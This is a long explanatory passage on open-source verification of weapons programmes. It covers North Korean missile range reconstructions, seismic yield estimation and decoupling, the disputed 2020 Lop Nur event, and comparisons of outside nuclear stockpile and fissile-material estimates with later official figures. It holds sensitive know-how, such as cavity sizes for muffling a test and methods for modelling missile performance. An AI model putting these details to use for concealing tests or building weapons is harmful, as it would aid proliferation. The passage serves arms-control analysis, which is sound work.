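To calculate the losses properly, the program adds up the forces on the missile at one-second intervals and updates its speed and position each time. The forces are thrust, gravity, drag and two small effects of the Earth's rotation. Drag depends on the air density ρ, the missile's cross-sectional area *A*, its speed *v* and a coefficient *C* for its shape:

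$$F_{\text{drag}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, C A v^2$$

The Earth's rotation has little effect on the range of a Scud, which flies 6 kilometers farther to the east than to the west. The difference is 175 kilometers for North Korea's two-stage Taepodong I, and for an intercontinental missile it can determine whether a city is in range.

### Rebuilding a missile from photographs

The simulation needs the missile's mass, thrust, fuel and burn time, and no government publishes these for a new weapon. Analysts get the length and diameter by scaling photographs against an object of known size. The dimensions give the volume of the tanks, and a guess at the type of fuel turns the volume into a mass. For the thrust, they measure how quickly the missile leaves the ground. If *a* is its upward acceleration, *g* the acceleration of gravity and *m* its mass, the thrust is

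$$T = m(g + a)$$

In Lewis, *North Korea's Hwasong-12 Missile*, researchers at the James Martin Center applied this method to a medium-sized missile that North Korea tested on 14 May 2017. They tracked it frame by frame through the first 3.5 seconds of a launch video. Assuming a mass of 30 tonnes, they calculated a thrust of nearly 50 tonnes, which implies a rise of about 40 meters in that time. Any error in the assumed mass causes a proportional error in the thrust, so they also looked for evidence of the mass. North Korea had released pictures of a crane lifting the empty missile. The researchers identified the model of the Japanese crane and estimated from the length and angle of its arm that workers had set it up to lift about 3.1 tonnes. They subtracted the weight of the payload, the hook, the lifting beam and two men riding on the missile, which left 2.1 tonnes for the airframe.

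The simulated missile followed the reported flight almost exactly, peaking above 2,000 kilometers and landing 787 kilometers from its launch point. On a flatter path, it would have flown about 4,500 kilometers with a 500-kilogram payload.

A close match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a different missile can fit the same flight. In 38 North's *A Quick Technical Analysis of the Hwasong-12* (2017), Ralph Savelsberg assumed an older and weaker engine, from a Soviet submarine missile, and an empty nose weighing only 150 kilograms. His simulated missile also reached an altitude of 2,000 kilometers and stayed up for nearly the reported half hour. But with a 650-kilogram payload, its range was about 3,700 kilometers, and he concluded that the test was no major step toward an intercontinental missile. Seven weeks later North Korea tested an intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, which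 Lewis identified as having the same engine as the Hwasong-12.

### From a lofted flight to a maximum range

North Korea fires its long-range missiles almost straight up so that they come down in the sea before reaching Japan. Analysts have to convert this lofted trajectory into the distance the missile would cover on the best path for range. Energy conservation gives a quick answer. If a missile coasts up to a peak height *h*, and *R* is the Earth's radius and *GM* its gravitational constant (398,600 in kilometers and seconds), it must have started with a speed of about

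$$v = \sqrt{2GM\left(\frac{1}{R} - \frac{1}{R+h}\right)}$$

The Hwasong-14 that North Korea launched on 28 July 2017 reached 3,725 kilometers and landed about 1,000 kilometers away. The formula gives 6.8 kilometers per second. The longest distance *D* that an object can cover over a round Earth at this speed is

$$D = 2R\arcsin\frac{Q}{2-Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{v^2R}{GM}$$

Here *Q* is 0.74 and the range is about 8,000 kilometers. On the day of the test, David Wright, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, calculated a range of 10,400 kilometers in *North Korean ICBM Appears Able to Reach Major US Cities* (Wright, 2017).

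Most of the difference comes from treating the missile as if it gained all its speed at launch. According to *Hwasong-14 (KN-20)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the missile's two stages burned for 151 and 224 seconds. During a vertical climb, gravity pulls directly against the motion, and over those 375 seconds it reduces the missile's speed by roughly 3.5 kilometers per second. On a slanting path, only part of gravity acts against the motion, so the same engines leave the missile faster at burnout. An object launched from the ground would need a starting speed of about 7.3 kilometers per second to travel 10,400 kilometers, so the missile only has to lose half a kilometer per second less to gravity than it did in the vertical climb. At these speeds, 7 percent more speed adds 30 percent to the range.

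The gap between the two calculations widens as missiles get larger. The simulations for earlier flights come from Wright's *Analysis of North Korea's Musudan Missile Test–Part 1* (2016), Lewis's Hwasong-12 model, and Wright's *North Korea Appears to Launch Missile with 6,700 km Range* (2017).

| Test | Peak height | Range from energy alone | Range from a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musudan, June 2016 | 1,400 km | 2,800 km | 3,000 km (Wright) |
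| Hwasong-12, May 2017 | 2,000 km | 4,100 km | 4,500 km (Lewis) |
| Hwasong-14, 4 July 2017 | 2,800 km | 5,800 km | 6,700 km (Wright) |
| Hwasong-14, 28 July 2017 | 3,725 km | 8,000 km | 10,400 km (Wright) |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis of North Korea's Musudan Missile Test–Part 2* describes an unusual check on Wright's calculated trajectory for the Musudan flight. North Korea released a photograph of a screen showing flight data, and the numbers an analyst read from it were close to Wright's. The propagandists could have planted the numbers, but they would have had little reason to, since the implied range of about 3,000 kilometers was too short to reach the US base on Guam.

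Outside analysts depend on governments for a missile's peak height and flight time, but governments don't always agree. Russia put the peak of the July 28 flight at 681 kilometers. The Diplomat's *North Korea's Second ICBM Test Introduced New Features* (2017) noted that this was close to the 703 kilometers US officials gave for the discarded first stage, and suggested that Russian radar had missed the second stage. The flight time supports that explanation. An object thrown to 681 kilometers comes down after about 14 minutes, and one thrown to 3,725 kilometers after about 43. The reported time was 47 minutes, and the slow start under power accounts for most of the other four.

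### What was the Hwasong-14 carrying?

Wright calculated the range of the missile as North Korea flew it. Los Angeles, Denver and Chicago appeared to be well within reach, and the Earth's rotation might put New York within reach too. He warned that nobody knew the weight of the missile's payload and that a heavier warhead would shorten the range.

In 38 North's *North Korea's Hwasong-14 ICBM*, Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, modeled the missile from its dimensions, its acceleration and the known performance of the Soviet engines he thought it used. He then calculated its range for different payloads. With a 500-kilogram payload, the range was 7,500 to 8,000 kilometers, about the distance from North Korea to Seattle.

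Wright's method needs very few assumptions about the missile, but it gives the right range for a nuclear attack only if the test payload weighed as much as a real warhead. Elleman's method doesn't depend on the test payload, but an error in the estimated fuel load or structural weight changes the result. Other analysts who modeled the missile disagreed with one another. After the first test, John Schilling suggested a range of up to 9,700 kilometers with a 500-kilogram payload in 38 North's *What is True and Not True About North Korea's Hwasong-14 ICBM* (2017). He later settled on about 8,000 kilometers with 500 to 600 kilograms. Theodore Postol, Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker got just under 6,000 kilometers for the same weight. Elleman called such differences minor, but a missile with a range of 8,000 kilometers could reach Seattle, while one with a range of 6,000 would fall well short.

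The rocket equation shows why the payload matters so much. Wright and two colleagues later assumed that the empty upper stage weighed 250 kilograms and that the 150 kilograms of fuel left in it at burnout was 5 percent of the total, which implies about 3,000 kilograms at ignition. If the exhaust speed was 2.8 kilometers per second, a plausible value for this type of engine, the stage adds 4.9 kilometers per second to a payload of 200 kilograms, 4.5 to one of 300 and 4.0 to one of 500. Taking Wright's 10,400 kilometers as the range with whatever the missile carried in July gives a rough range with a warhead of 500 kilograms:

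| Payload on the test flight | Range with 500 kg |
|---|---|
| 200 kg | 6,300 km |
| 300 kg | 7,600 km |
| 500 kg | 10,400 km |

The calculation somewhat overestimates the shorter ranges because it ignores how the extra weight affects the first stage. Even so, analysts who accepted every reported fact about the flight could estimate that the missile would reach anywhere from well short of Seattle to Chicago.

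Estimates of the payload varied just as widely. *David versus Goliath US irrationality and nuclear war in the Korean Peninsula* (2022), an Indian study, inferred a payload of 325 kilograms for the first test, on July 4. Schilling thought it was about 500 and the South Korean professor Jang Youngguen thought 900, according to Kim and Perrett in *Second North Korean ICBM Test Probably Used Lighter Payload*. Jang and Schilling agreed that North Korea had lightened the payload for the second test. In 38 North's *What Next for North Korea's ICBM?* (2017), Schilling put the second payload at 300 to 350 kilograms and suspected that engineers had also added two small engines to the upper stage.

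Separate evidence came from a camera in northern Japan belonging to the public broadcaster NHK, which filmed a glowing object falling from the sky at the right time and place. *Video Analysis of the Reentry of North Korea's July 28, 2017 Missile* (Acton, Lewis and Wright, 2018) examines whether the object could have been a reentry vehicle, the heat-resistant shell that protects a warhead on its way down.

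Air slows a light, broad object high in the atmosphere, while a heavy, pointed one keeps its speed until much lower. Engineers express this as the ballistic coefficient, where *W* is the object's weight and *C* and *A* are again its drag coefficient and cross-sectional area:

$$\beta = \frac{W}{CA}$$

A reentry vehicle of at least 250 kilograms, falling nose first, should have had a coefficient of 15 kilonewtons per square meter or more. To measure the object's coefficient, the three analysts calibrated the images against landmarks in daylight pictures from the same cameras. They tested the calibration by calculating the height of an island in the view of a second NHK camera, and were off by 3 percent. Their result for a bridge tower in the first camera's view was almost a third too high, so they relied mainly on the second camera. The full text, posted by Lewis (2018) as *DPRK RV Video Analysis*,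 reports that the object slowed from 6.2 to 5.1 kilometers per second between heights of about 48 and 30 kilometers. That implied a coefficient of about 1, far too low for a realistic warhead, even a tumbling one. A tumbling upper stage with some leftover fuel would fit, either alone or with a very light reentry vehicle still attached.

They could not rule out that a heavier reentry vehicle had separated, stayed nose first and begun to glow only below 30 kilometers, where thick cloud might have hidden it. They thought this somewhat unlikely, because the cloud would have had to block all the light for several seconds, and higher clouds had let through most of the filmed object's light. But they concluded that the videos gave no information about how well North Korea's reentry vehicles worked.

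Elleman took the analysis to show "with reasonable confidence" that the payload was 200 kilograms or less. He wrote that with 150 to 200 kilograms in the rebuilt missiles, all the models gave Wright's range of 10,400 kilometers, which resolved the dispute. His conclusion goes further than the video paper, which put the limit at about 250 kilograms and left open the case of the hidden vehicle. His numbers are also hard to reconcile. He says that raising the payload from 250 to 300 kilograms cuts the range by 1,600 kilometers, yet raising it from 200 to 500 kilograms cuts his range by only 2,400 to 2,900 kilometers.

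His main conclusion is still probably right. The video, the higher second flight and several independent models suggest a light payload, so the missile could probably not have carried a North Korean warhead to Chicago. According to Mecklin (2017), *North Korea's Hwasong-14, at a glance*, Postol, Schiller and Schmucker said "with certainty" that it could not deliver one anywhere in the 48 contiguous states. That claim was too strong, because the payload was unknown and a change of 100 kilograms in it shifts the estimated range by more than 1,000 kilometers. The question became less important in November 2017, when North Korea tested a much larger missile, the Hwasong-15.

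### A missile that doesn't coast

All of these range calculations assume that the missile follows a ballistic path, coasting like a thrown stone once its engines stop. North Korea's KN-23, a short-range missile that Russia has fired at Ukraine, doesn't follow such a path. Two ballistic missiles of the same type that peak at the same height should fly about the same distance. In July 2019, two KN-23s both peaked at 50 kilometers, but one flew 430 kilometers and the other flew 690.

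In March 2026 Savelsberg reconstructed these flights in 38 North's *Assessing the Maneuverability of North Korea's KN-23/Hwasong-11A SRBM*. Unlike analysts of the Hwasong-14, he had wreckage to work from. A 2019 assessment published by the United Nations had given the missile the same size as Russia's similar-looking Iskander, 0.92 meters across and 7.4 meters long, but pieces recovered in Ukraine showed that the diameter was 1.1 meters. Savelsberg used that figure to scale a photograph of a launch from a railway car and got a length of 8.77 meters. A cylinder of that size has about 70 percent more volume than one with the earlier dimensions, so assuming that the KN-23 was a copy had caused a large error.

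He also considered whether North Korea had stretched the photograph to mislead analysts. The railway car's roof doors were hanging down its sides, and their height in the picture matched the width of the opening they had covered. Stretching the photograph would have changed one of these measurements more than the other.

His simulation reproduced the two July flights if both missiles followed the same low path and one then used its fins to pull up and glide farther. The simulation needed two such maneuvers to match an 800-kilometer flight in September 2021. Without any, the missile's greatest range was 674 kilometers, close to the 650-kilometer maximum in Ukrainian assessments. An analyst who treated 650 kilometers as a hard limit would overlook targets that the missile can reach.

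Maneuvers slow the missile, and by the end of the 2021 flight it was barely faster than sound, which makes it easier to shoot down. Wright and Tracy found that hypersonic gliders can also lose much of their speed and range when they turn in mid-flight. Like the Hwasong-14 estimates, the KN-23 simulation depends on reported heights and distances. The strongest evidence for the simulation is that it reproduced several quite different flights from one set of measurements, which is harder than adjusting a model to match a single test.

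### From magnitude to yield

For underground nuclear tests, the trace is a seismic wave. The body-wave magnitude *m* measures the size of the first waves to arrive, which travel through the Earth's interior, and each whole unit means ground motion ten times larger. Seismologists have fitted many relations between magnitude and yield. A common one, for well-contained explosions in hard rock at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is

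$$m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$$

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons of TNT. To find the yield, an analyst turns it around:

$$Y = 10^{(m-4.45)/0.75}$$

North Korea's most powerful test was on 3 September 2017. The US Geological Survey measured its magnitude as 6.3, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide monitoring network, measured 6.1. The formula gives a yield of 293 kilotons for magnitude 6.3 and 158 kilotons for 6.1. A gap of 0.2 is ordinary because the agencies use different stations and procedures, but the relation is logarithmic, so that gap multiplies the yield by 1.85. Japan's defense ministry adopted an estimate of 160 kilotons after the CTBTO settled on 6.1, and this may differ from estimates near 300 only because they use different magnitudes.

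The largest assumption is in the number 4.45, which reflects the geology of one test site. Hard, wet rock transmits much of an explosion's energy as seismic waves, but dry, porous rock absorbs energy as its pores collapse, so the same bomb produces a weaker signal. If porous rock cuts the ground motion to a fifth, an analyst who assumes hard rock will underestimate the yield by a factor of eight or nine.

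Analysts also tend to underestimate the yield of a small test if they ignore that it was buried deeper than containment required. A one-kiloton explosion needs roughly 120 meters of rock above it to contain the gases, and a 150-kiloton explosion needs about 640. North Korea tested under several hundred meters of mountain, far more than its small early devices required. Deeper rock presses harder on the explosion, so the cavity is smaller and the long-period waves are weaker.

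A government can also weaken the signal by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb inside a cavity large enough that the pressure on the walls is too low to crush the rock. The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 and reduced the signal by a factor of about 70. The Soviet Union also tested it in salt, at Azgir. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that a spherical cavity works best and that tunnel-shaped ones reduce the signal by a factor of about 5 to 10. He estimates that hiding one kiloton would take a cavity about 20 meters in radius. Miners would have to remove some 33,000 cubic meters of rock, and satellite images might show the heap. In hard rock, radioactive gas may also escape through cracks, so salt is safer for hiding a test.

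### The Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

Geology became a political question in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress, based on seismic magnitudes, that Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit.

The US government derived its formula for converting seismic magnitude to yield from its own Nevada tests, whose yields it knew. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and partly soft, which weakens seismic waves, while the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk sits on old, cold, rigid rock that transmits them much better. A Soviet bomb therefore produced a larger magnitude than an American bomb of the same yield, and the Nevada formula overestimated Soviet yields. Academic seismologists put the offset at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. With an offset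 of 0.35, an analyst using the Nevada formula would estimate about 440 kilotons for a Soviet test of exactly 150. Government analysts did apply a correction, but critics said it was too small. If it fell short by 0.2 units, they would still estimate 277 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test.

Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey made this case in Scientific American in 1982 and argued that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit. Their opponents replied, fairly, that the correction was itself an estimate and that no American had measured a large Soviet explosion at the site. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, in a project led by Thomas Cochran, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The recordings supported the view that the ground there transmits seismic waves efficiently. The Reagan administration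 lowered its estimates of Soviet yields the same year. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the statistical studies and found the Soviet record consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons.

The two governments then tested the method directly. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured one near Semipalatinsk. Both teams placed a cable in a hole close to the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, which required no assumption about the rock thousands of kilometers away. Sykes and Göran Ekström compared the on-site results for the Soviet explosion with distant seismic records and reported in 1989 that they agreed closely, at between 110 and 125 kilotons.

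This result strongly supported the seismologists, although it came from a single explosion of a size agreed in advance. The explosion calibrated one test site and was little help in estimating the yield of a bomb in another kind of rock. It also needed the consent of the government whose compliance was in question. The treaty finally entered into force in 1990 with rules for on-site measurement.

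### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he also accused China of preparing tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and of using decoupling to hide its activities. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he placed about 720 kilometers away at Lop Nur, China's test site. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* gives the time as 9:18 Greenwich time. Yeaw saw very little chance that the event was anything but a single explosion. China called the accusation groundless.

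The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It said that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these events were far below that level, and that the data alone are not enough to assess the cause with confidence. The single explosion Yeaw describes would explain only one of the two events.

Seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes partly by comparing types of wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and sends out strong compression waves, while a slipping fault produces relatively more sideways shaking. Ben Dando, who heads verification work at the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the ratio of these waves in the suspected test was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was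 weak and came from one station, so he thought a natural event was still possible and said experts could neither confirm nor deny a test.

Other events at Lop Nur show how much a stronger signal would help. Six groups of seismometers across Europe automatically detected a Chinese test in June 1994, with signals from 57 to almost 900 times the background noise (Mykkeltveit and colleagues, 1994). In 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event near the site produced ground motion about 100 times larger than the 2020 event did, so its waves could be compared with those of past tests and earthquakes. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that it looked more like the earthquakes.

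The yield is as uncertain as the cause. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tonnes of TNT for a magnitude of 2.75, while Dando suggested perhaps tens of tonnes. Dando's estimate is the better guide because seismologists fitted the formula to explosions thousands of times larger. He said the yield could have been hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton if the explosion was decoupled, meaning set off in a cavity that weakens the seismic signal. For several hundred tonnes to look like tens of tonnes, Chinese engineers would have had to weaken the signal by a factor of ten or more, which is at or beyond what a tunnel-shaped cavity achieves, according to Kitov's figures.

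Kitov also searched the monitoring network's records again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals shaped like those from earlier events in the same area. News reports had given the date of the alleged test but not the time, so he covered June 21 to 23. He found 30 small events, 12 of them on June 22. Most occurred during the day and in places with a history of activity, which suggested mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed these automatic detections. The network's official bulletin lists only one event in the area that day. It came more than an hour after the alleged test, and Kitov considered it too strong, at magnitude 3.87, to be mistaken for the test. His method detected many small events that the bulletin leaves out, but he identified none of them as a nuclear explosion.

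Satellite images were also inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez found no indications of a test on that date, although a small explosion deep in a tunnel might not be visible to satellites. The images do show new buildings and at least one new tunnel in recent years, which is consistent with a range of experiments, including ones without a nuclear explosion.

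The claim of decoupling makes the allegation very hard to test with seismic data. A successfully hidden explosion and a tiny earthquake would both produce a faint signal, so a faint signal doesn't favor either explanation. The only other seismic evidence is the wave ratio from one station, which favors an explosion only modestly and doesn't distinguish a nuclear one from a chemical one. The US government may have other intelligence, but Yeaw declined to say whether it did, and PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, noted that no other government had confirmed the claim. Once the test-ban treaty enters into force, inspectors could visit a suspected site to look for radioactive gas and fresh excavation, but nine of the countries whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, haven't ratified it.

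## How the weapons estimates compared with figures released later

The cause of the June 2020 signal from Lop Nur is still disputed. Some older estimates could be checked, often decades later, when a government declassified its figures or former insiders published theirs.

An estimate can be tested against an official figure only if it was published first and both numbers describe the same thing on the same date. In *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, Norris and Kristensen list 9,400 US warheads for 2009, including about 2,700 deployed and 2,500 in reserve. Those two groups make a stockpile of 5,200, close to the government's figure of 5,113 for that September. The other 4,200 must be mostly retired warheads, which the official figure leaves out. Comparing the official figure with all 9,400 would therefore overstate the error, at 84 percent.

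| Quantity and date | Outside estimate | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stockpile, 1984 | 26,000 | 23,459 | +11% |
| US stockpile at its peak | 31,700 | 31,255 | +1% |
| US stockpile, 2009 | 5,200, later 5,100 | 5,113 | +1.7%, later −0.3% |
| US stockpile, 2013 | 4,650 | 4,804 | −3% |
| US stockpile, 2020 | 3,800 | 3,750 | +1% |
| US stockpile, 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | −1% |
| Retired US warheads, 2020 | 1,750 | about 2,000 | −12% |
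| Retired US warheads, 2023 | 1,336 | about 2,000 | −33% |
| US weapon-grade plutonium, 1984 | 90 ± 7 t | about 80 t* | +12% |
| US weapon-grade uranium for weapons | 550 ± 60 t | below 663 t* | up to −17% |
| Soviet plutonium, 1984 | at most 140 ± 25 t | about 100 t* | limit held |
| Soviet warheads, 1986 | about 33,000 | 45,000 | −27% |
| Chinese warheads, 2011 | up to 3,000 | low 200s (in 2020) | more than tenfold |

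*\* Adjusted to the estimate's date or definition by the rough calculations below.*

### The American stockpile

A Pentagon fact sheet released in May 2010, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, established the outside analysts' reputation for accuracy. It gave the stockpile as 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. The analysts' latest estimate was 5,100, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Ploughshares Fund's *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts*. Kristensen, in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, used the analysts' February 2009 estimate instead and reported an error of 87 warheads. Both comparisons are correct, because the analysts had lowered their estimate in between. Analysts who publish every year get several chances to come close, but even the larger error here was under 2 percent.

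The Pentagon also released a total for every year back to 1962. The Department of Energy had already declassified the totals for 1945 to 1961 in 1993, according to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010). Outsiders came close on the peak, which Carnegie Endowment (2005) put at 31,700 warheads in 1966. The official figure is 31,255 in 1967. They were less accurate in 1984, when the *Databook* overstated the arsenal by about 2,500 warheads. Robert Norris's comment to the Post is fair for 2009 but generous for 1984: "We were pretty close all along -- sometimes right on the button."

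The Norris and Kristensen table gives 10,527 warheads for 2001, and the official figure is 10,526. Counting launchers can't produce a match that close, so the analysts had probably obtained an official number, or enough parts of one to add up.

In 2013, an official statement put the cut in the US nuclear stockpile since 1967 at 87 percent, which implied 4,063 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* describes how Kristensen, whose own estimate was 4,650, asked Donald Cook, the senior weapons official responsible for the statement, whether he had meant 87 percent. Cook replied that it was an error and that the right figure was about 85 percent. In 2014, the government published the total, 4,804 warheads, in *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*.

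The outside estimate was accurate enough to reveal an error of about 740 warheads by a senior official, but it was not fully independent. *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* (Kristensen, 2014) says that the estimate rested partly on Cook's email. A cut of 85 percent, rounded to the nearest whole number, fits any stockpile from about 4,530 to 4,840, so anyone could have come within 6 percent of the released figure using the email alone.

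The remaining errors come mostly from misjudging how fast warheads were retired, which depends on policy and is hard for outsiders to observe. In 2010 Kristensen expected planned cuts to bring the stockpile to about 4,600 warheads by 2012, but in September 2013 it was still 200 above that. The estimate of 3,708 for 2023 was carried over from Kristensen and Korda's *United States nuclear weapons, 2022* (2022).

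Retired warheads were much harder to estimate than the stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* explains that the group's analysts had assumed the government was still dismantling about 300 a year, when the rate had fallen to 184. The same error had grown by the next release. *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports about 2,000 retired warheads in storage, against the Federation's estimate of 1,336. Adding these to the stockpile gives a total inventory of roughly 5,750, so the published estimate of 5,044 was 12 percent too low. The often-cited 1 percent error applies only to the stockpile.

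Once the government released the yearly figures, analysts could calculate the number of retired warheads. There were about 2,500 in September 2014. By September 2020 the military had retired another 967 and the Department of Energy had dismantled 1,432, which left 2,035. The Notebook's current estimate, 1,342 at the start of 2026, may also be too low. For the number to fall that far from 2,000 in September 2023, the government would have had to dismantle about 280 warheads a year, four times as many as it dismantled in 2023.

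An accurate total also doesn't confirm the breakdown behind it. *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010* (Norris and Kristensen, 2010), written just after the release, gave a total of "about 5,113" warheads, but the 2,468 operational warheads and about 2,600 in reserve that it listed add up to 5,068. Norris and Kristensen had evidently taken the total from the government and rounded the reserve to fit. Their estimate of 500 non-strategic weapons couldn't be checked, because the Pentagon didn't say how many it had. Released totals also don't show why the stockpile changed. It grew by 20 warheads between 2018 and 2019, and the federation first suggested that these were new low-yield warheads for submarines, then added that the military might have taken some old ones out of retirement.

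### Plutonium and uranium

The Department of Energy's *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, published in 1996, gives a government inventory of 99.5 tonnes in September 1994. The Princeton group's round figure of 100 tonnes, from 1985, is so close partly by luck. The 99.5 tonnes include all the lower-grade plutonium, while the group had counted only about half of what the Department planned to upgrade. Weapon-grade plutonium alone came to about 85 tonnes.

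The comparable estimate is 90 ± 7 tonnes for the start of 1984. US reactors kept making weapon-grade plutonium until 1988. If they added about 5 tonnes in that time, the stock at the start of 1984 was about 80 tonnes, and the estimate was some 12 percent too high, slightly outside its stated error.

The errors were larger for the two individual production sites. Von Hippel and colleagues had calculated from reactor heat that Savannah River produced 49 tonnes, or about 44 after deductions for tritium and other isotopes. The official total is 36 tonnes, even though it includes production up to 1988. For Hanford's eight original reactors they had calculated 49 tonnes. The official figure for weapon-grade plutonium from the whole site is 54.5 tonnes, including some from a ninth reactor. The overestimate for Savannah River and the probable underestimate for Hanford partly cancelled out.

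Tritium production may explain much of the Savannah River error. Cochran and colleagues thought that the reactors there made tritium continuously as a by-product, which reduced plutonium output by 0.144 grams per megawatt-day, or about 8 tonnes over 57.5 million megawatt-days. The Princeton balance subtracted 4 ± 4 tonnes for periods when reactors were dedicated to tritium, but nothing separately for the by-product. The records of heat were accurate, and the error came from assuming that Savannah River used its neutrons to make plutonium as efficiently as Hanford did.

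The uranium comparison is less exact. The Department finished its account of highly enriched uranium, *Striking a Balance*, in 2001 and released it in 2006. At the end of September 1996 the government held 741 tonnes, containing 620 tonnes of uranium-235, which is equivalent to 663 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium at 93.5 percent enrichment. The 1986 estimate was 550 ± 60 tonnes, but it covered only uranium in weapons or available for them, while the official total also includes reactor fuel and other non-weapons material. Adding back the 50 tonnes that the Princeton group had set aside for unidentified non-weapons stocks raises the estimate to 600 tonnes, about 10 percent below the official 663. Cochran and colleagues preferred 500 tonnes, which now looks too low.

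The best later figure for Soviet plutonium comes from Anatoli Diakov, a Moscow physicist who reconstructed the output of each production site. In *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011), he estimated a total of 145 ± 8 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. This is close to the krypton estimate of 140 ± 25 tonnes but doesn't confirm it, because Diakov's total runs to 2010, when the last reactor closed, and the krypton figure stops at the start of 1984.

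About 15 of his 145 tonnes date from after 1994. If Soviet reactors made another 30 tonnes between 1984 and 1994, which is plausible given that they began to close in 1987, the total at the start of 1984 was about 100 tonnes. The krypton figure was therefore about 40 percent too high. But von Hippel and colleagues had offered it only as an upper limit, and the total was indeed below it. Their corrected figure of about 115 tonnes was closer.

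### The Soviet warhead count

Western analysts did much worse on Soviet warheads. In September 1993 the New York Times reported that Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, had said the Soviet arsenal peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. Western estimates had generally been about 12,000 lower. Mikhailov also said that Russia had more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, roughly twice what most outsiders had assumed.

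Some of the gap may be due to retired warheads, since Mikhailov didn't say whether his figure included them. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* estimates that 4,277 Soviet warheads were awaiting dismantlement in 1986. Without them, the active arsenal would have been about 40,700, and the Western estimates would still have been almost a fifth too low. Analysts could count silos and submarines, but they had little evidence about short-range weapons and spares in storage, which probably accounted for most of the missing warheads.

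By 2005 the Carnegie Endowment put the Soviet peak at just over 40,700 warheads. Adding Brookings' figure of 4,277 retired warheads gives almost exactly 45,000. Analysts are very unlikely to have reached that sum by counting. More probably they took Mikhailov's total and divided it into active and retired warheads, so the published figures' agreement with his total doesn't confirm it. Kristensen wrote in 2010 that, to his knowledge, Russia had disclosed nothing about the size of its stockpile. Mikhailov's figure, coming from a minister, is better informed than an outside estimate, but nobody has been able to check it against records.

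US intelligence agencies had satellites and intercepts but were not much more certain than open-source analysts. In 1992 Lawrence Gershwin, the senior US intelligence officer for strategic programs, told Congress that about 30,000 warheads remained in the former Soviet Union, give or take 5,000.

### Three thousand Chinese warheads

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist teaching at Georgetown University, and a team of students completed a 363-page study of China's military tunnels. Chinese state media had reported that the country's missile force had dug about 5,000 kilometers of them. The students translated military journals, collected satellite images and searched Chinese websites. Karber argued that a network that large cast doubt on the usual estimates of a few hundred warheads, and that China might have as many as 3,000.

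The tunnels were real, and he had reason to complain that Western analysts had paid them little attention. The warhead number had much weaker support. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the high figures back to an unsupported internet posting from the mid-1990s. The Washington Post reported that the students had also used a fictional television drama about Chinese artillery soldiers.

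The inference from tunnel length to warhead numbers was also weak, because no model connected the two. A country with few missiles has more reason to dig tunnels than a country with many, because each missile lost in a first strike matters more to it.

Karber's figure of 3,000 warheads could have been checked against China's supply of fissile material. At 4 kilograms of plutonium each, 3,000 warheads would need 12 tonnes. Kristensen and colleagues now use an assessment that China has about 2.9 tonnes, which is less than 1 kilogram per warhead. Karber could have been right only if outsiders had missed three quarters of China's plutonium, or if most of the warheads used uranium alone. The estimated 14 tonnes of uranium would have been far too little for that many uranium warheads.

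China has never published a total for its nuclear warheads, so the best later figure is the Pentagon's estimate of the low 200s for 2020. That intelligence estimate could be wrong, but hardly by a factor of ten. The study still had some effect. In the defense law for 2013, Congress ordered the commander of US nuclear forces to report on China's tunnels.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is a harder case for the field because analysts were wrong about whether a program existed at all. During the 1980s Iraq secretly built plants to enrich uranium. It relied mainly on calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, so few analysts expected another country to use them.

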